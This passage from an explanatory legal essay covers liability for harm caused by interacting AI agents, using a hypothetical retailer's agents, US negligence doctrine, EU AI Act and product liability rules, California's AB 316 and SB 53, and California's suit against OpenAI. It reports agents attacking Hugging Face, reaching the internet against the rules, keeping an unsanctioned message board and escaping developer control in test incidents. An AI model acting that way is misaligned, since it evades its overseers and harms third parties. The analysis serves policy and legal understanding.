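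The case changes if someone outside the companies is hurt. Suppose the retailer fixes its stock formula by having the stock agent count returned kettles. A customer returns one and writes that it leaks boiling water. The refund agent pays, the fraud agent confirms the claim is honest, and the stock agent puts the kettle back on sale because it never receives the complaint. The next buyer is scalded, even though all three agents have again done as instructed.

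To decide whether the retailer was negligent, an American court might use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is due if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is its cost, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. Inspecting ten returned kettles a day at two minutes each costs about $10. If a scald costs the victim $20,000, the inspection is worthwhile once the chance of one exceeds 1 in 2,000 per day. The retailer did not need to foresee anything about its agents to know that returned kettles may be faulty.

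A company could still be liable even if it followed its own procedures, or those of its whole industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug operators did not supply them.

| | Negligence | Strict liability for a defective product |
|---|---|---|
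| **Kettle manufacturer** | Liable if careless design or production caused the leak | Liable if the kettle was already defective when it left the factory |
| **Retailer** | Probably liable for skipping a cheap inspection | Possibly liable as the maker of the agent system |
| **Fraud agent's supplier** | Probably not liable, since it checked only honesty | Liable only if its component was defective and caused the harm |
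| **Model developer** | Probably not liable unless it ignored a relevant fault | Liable only if the model was a defective component and caused the harm |

Negligence is enough here because the precaution is obvious. Strict liability matters more when no reasonable inspection or test would have revealed the danger, because the buyer would then have no negligence claim but might still recover from the maker of the defective product.

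### The European Union's rules

Most of the AI Act's heavier duties depend on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III does not list refunds, but if the retailer used its refund agent to shortlist job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

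Intended purpose is hard to use as a test for an agent that can do a very wide range of tasks, and the instructions seldom cover emergent behaviour. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines to include the results of interaction with other AI systems. Applying that requirement again depends on what counts as foreseeable.

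Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules could protect a reviewer from becoming a moral crumple zone, because a company cannot meet its duty just by assigning someone to monitor the system.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also adds fines for companies that fail to share information along the supply chain, which will matter once those duties begin. Meanwhile, the retailer has lighter duties,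 such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

Compensation comes under separate rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises strict liability for defective products and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and several of its provisions suit agents well:

- A court assessing a defect must consider a product's ability to learn, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.
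- A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, which may include a retailer that builds its own agents.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut this.
- Companies liable for the same damage can each have to pay all of it.

The last rule determines who bears the loss if one company goes bankrupt. Suppose a scalded customer's loss is €20,000 and both companies are liable, the retailer for 70% of the responsibility and the supplier for 30%. If the supplier cannot pay, the customer can collect the whole amount from the retailer. If each company owed only its own share, the customer would be left €6,000 short.

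The directive leaves a gap where behaviour was unforeseeable. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is a stricter test than showing that the company itself did not know, and published research on interacting agents will make it harder to meet. Claims are also limited to people who suffer injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. The retailer therefore could not use the directive to recover its lost kettle sales.

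National laws may be late and may differ. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their legislation, while twelve other states had drafts. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence based on the state of knowledge, so an undiscoverable defect could lead to compensation there but not in Germany. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

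### California's rules

The California Legislature's *California § 1714.46* (2025), known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

AB 316 therefore closes less of the responsibility gap than it may seem to. In the kettle case, the retailer could not blame its agents' independence, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the injury, or that the manufacturer was mainly at fault. The person suing must still prove the rest of the claim. The bill analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) cites the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

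A second law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Covering internal use is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

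### Who must report what

| Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system in the EU | A serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deployer of a high-risk system in the EU | A serious incident | The provider first, then the authority | Immediately |
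| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU | A serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Frontier developer under SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Large frontier developer under SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months |
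| Company responsible for personal data in the EU | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |

*Article 73* of the AI Act sets the deadlines in the first row, which run from when the provider, or sometimes the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link. It may send an incomplete report first, which is sensible when several agents are involved and nobody yet knows which contributed. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' guide to draft guidance on these reports, explains that a deployer takes over the provider's duties if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

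The start date for Article 73 incident reporting on high-risk systems is slightly unclear. The 2026 regulation does not name Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too. That reading is more practical, since a company can hardly report on a high-risk system before the classification applies.

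Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' first message board when they rebuilt a server in July 2026, which shows why such a rule is useful. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, and could still switch off a dangerous agent while keeping its memory and logs.

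Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the two California deadlines for reporting incidents, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the quarterly one. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but not if the developer was running a test designed to produce that behaviour. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, although it is the kind of near miss other developers could learn from.

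The public will not see the reports themselves, which the California Legislature exempted from the state's public records law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, but anonymised summaries will do little to help a company choose between suppliers.

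Only the last row of the table applies to the retailer's refund agent. The retailer may have 72 hours to report a breach if the agent emails one customer's address to another, but it could lose $80,000 to false claims without having to tell any AI regulator. The retailer could still write a duty to report into its contracts. A supplier required to disclose repeated timeouts within a day would have warned the retailer long before its shelves were empty.

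### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. The state did not base its case on negligence towards a particular victim.

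California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

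OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes the company's spokesperson as describing an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a new disclosure framework, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

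No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's own account partly supports the state on foreseeability, since staff saw the agents' message board and forbidden internet access weeks before the attack. The company is right that other laboratories have had similar problems, but *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a common failing can still be unreasonable. The figures of 80 and 27 are harder to assess without knowing how each side defined a loss of control.

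California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change OpenAI's practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would be far larger if the court counted each person the company had misled as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require some of the safeguards that OpenAI has so far adopted voluntarily.

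A coalition of 15 states is also seeking answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's claims include product liability and negligence. Although that case concerns a chatbot rather than an agent, it may help show how American courts apply those doctrines to a language model.

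### What developers disclose, and NIST's standards

A victim or deployer often has to rely on what a developer has chosen to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined such disclosures for 30 prominent agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

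The index relies mainly on public information, so a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test. It also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Still, a buyer who cannot see the results is in much the same position whether the developer kept them private or has none. The retailer should ask for the results before signing a contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

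Common standards would make those results easier to compare. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST had already asked the public how to secure agents, and its cyber security centre proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do.

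NIST's standards are usually voluntary, but a contract can require them, and a court can use them as evidence of what reasonable care involves. If a standard included a rule against treating a missing reply as approval, a retailer that ignored it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A standard that covered only single agents would help the scalded customer less, because the injury depended on a warning reaching one agent but not another.
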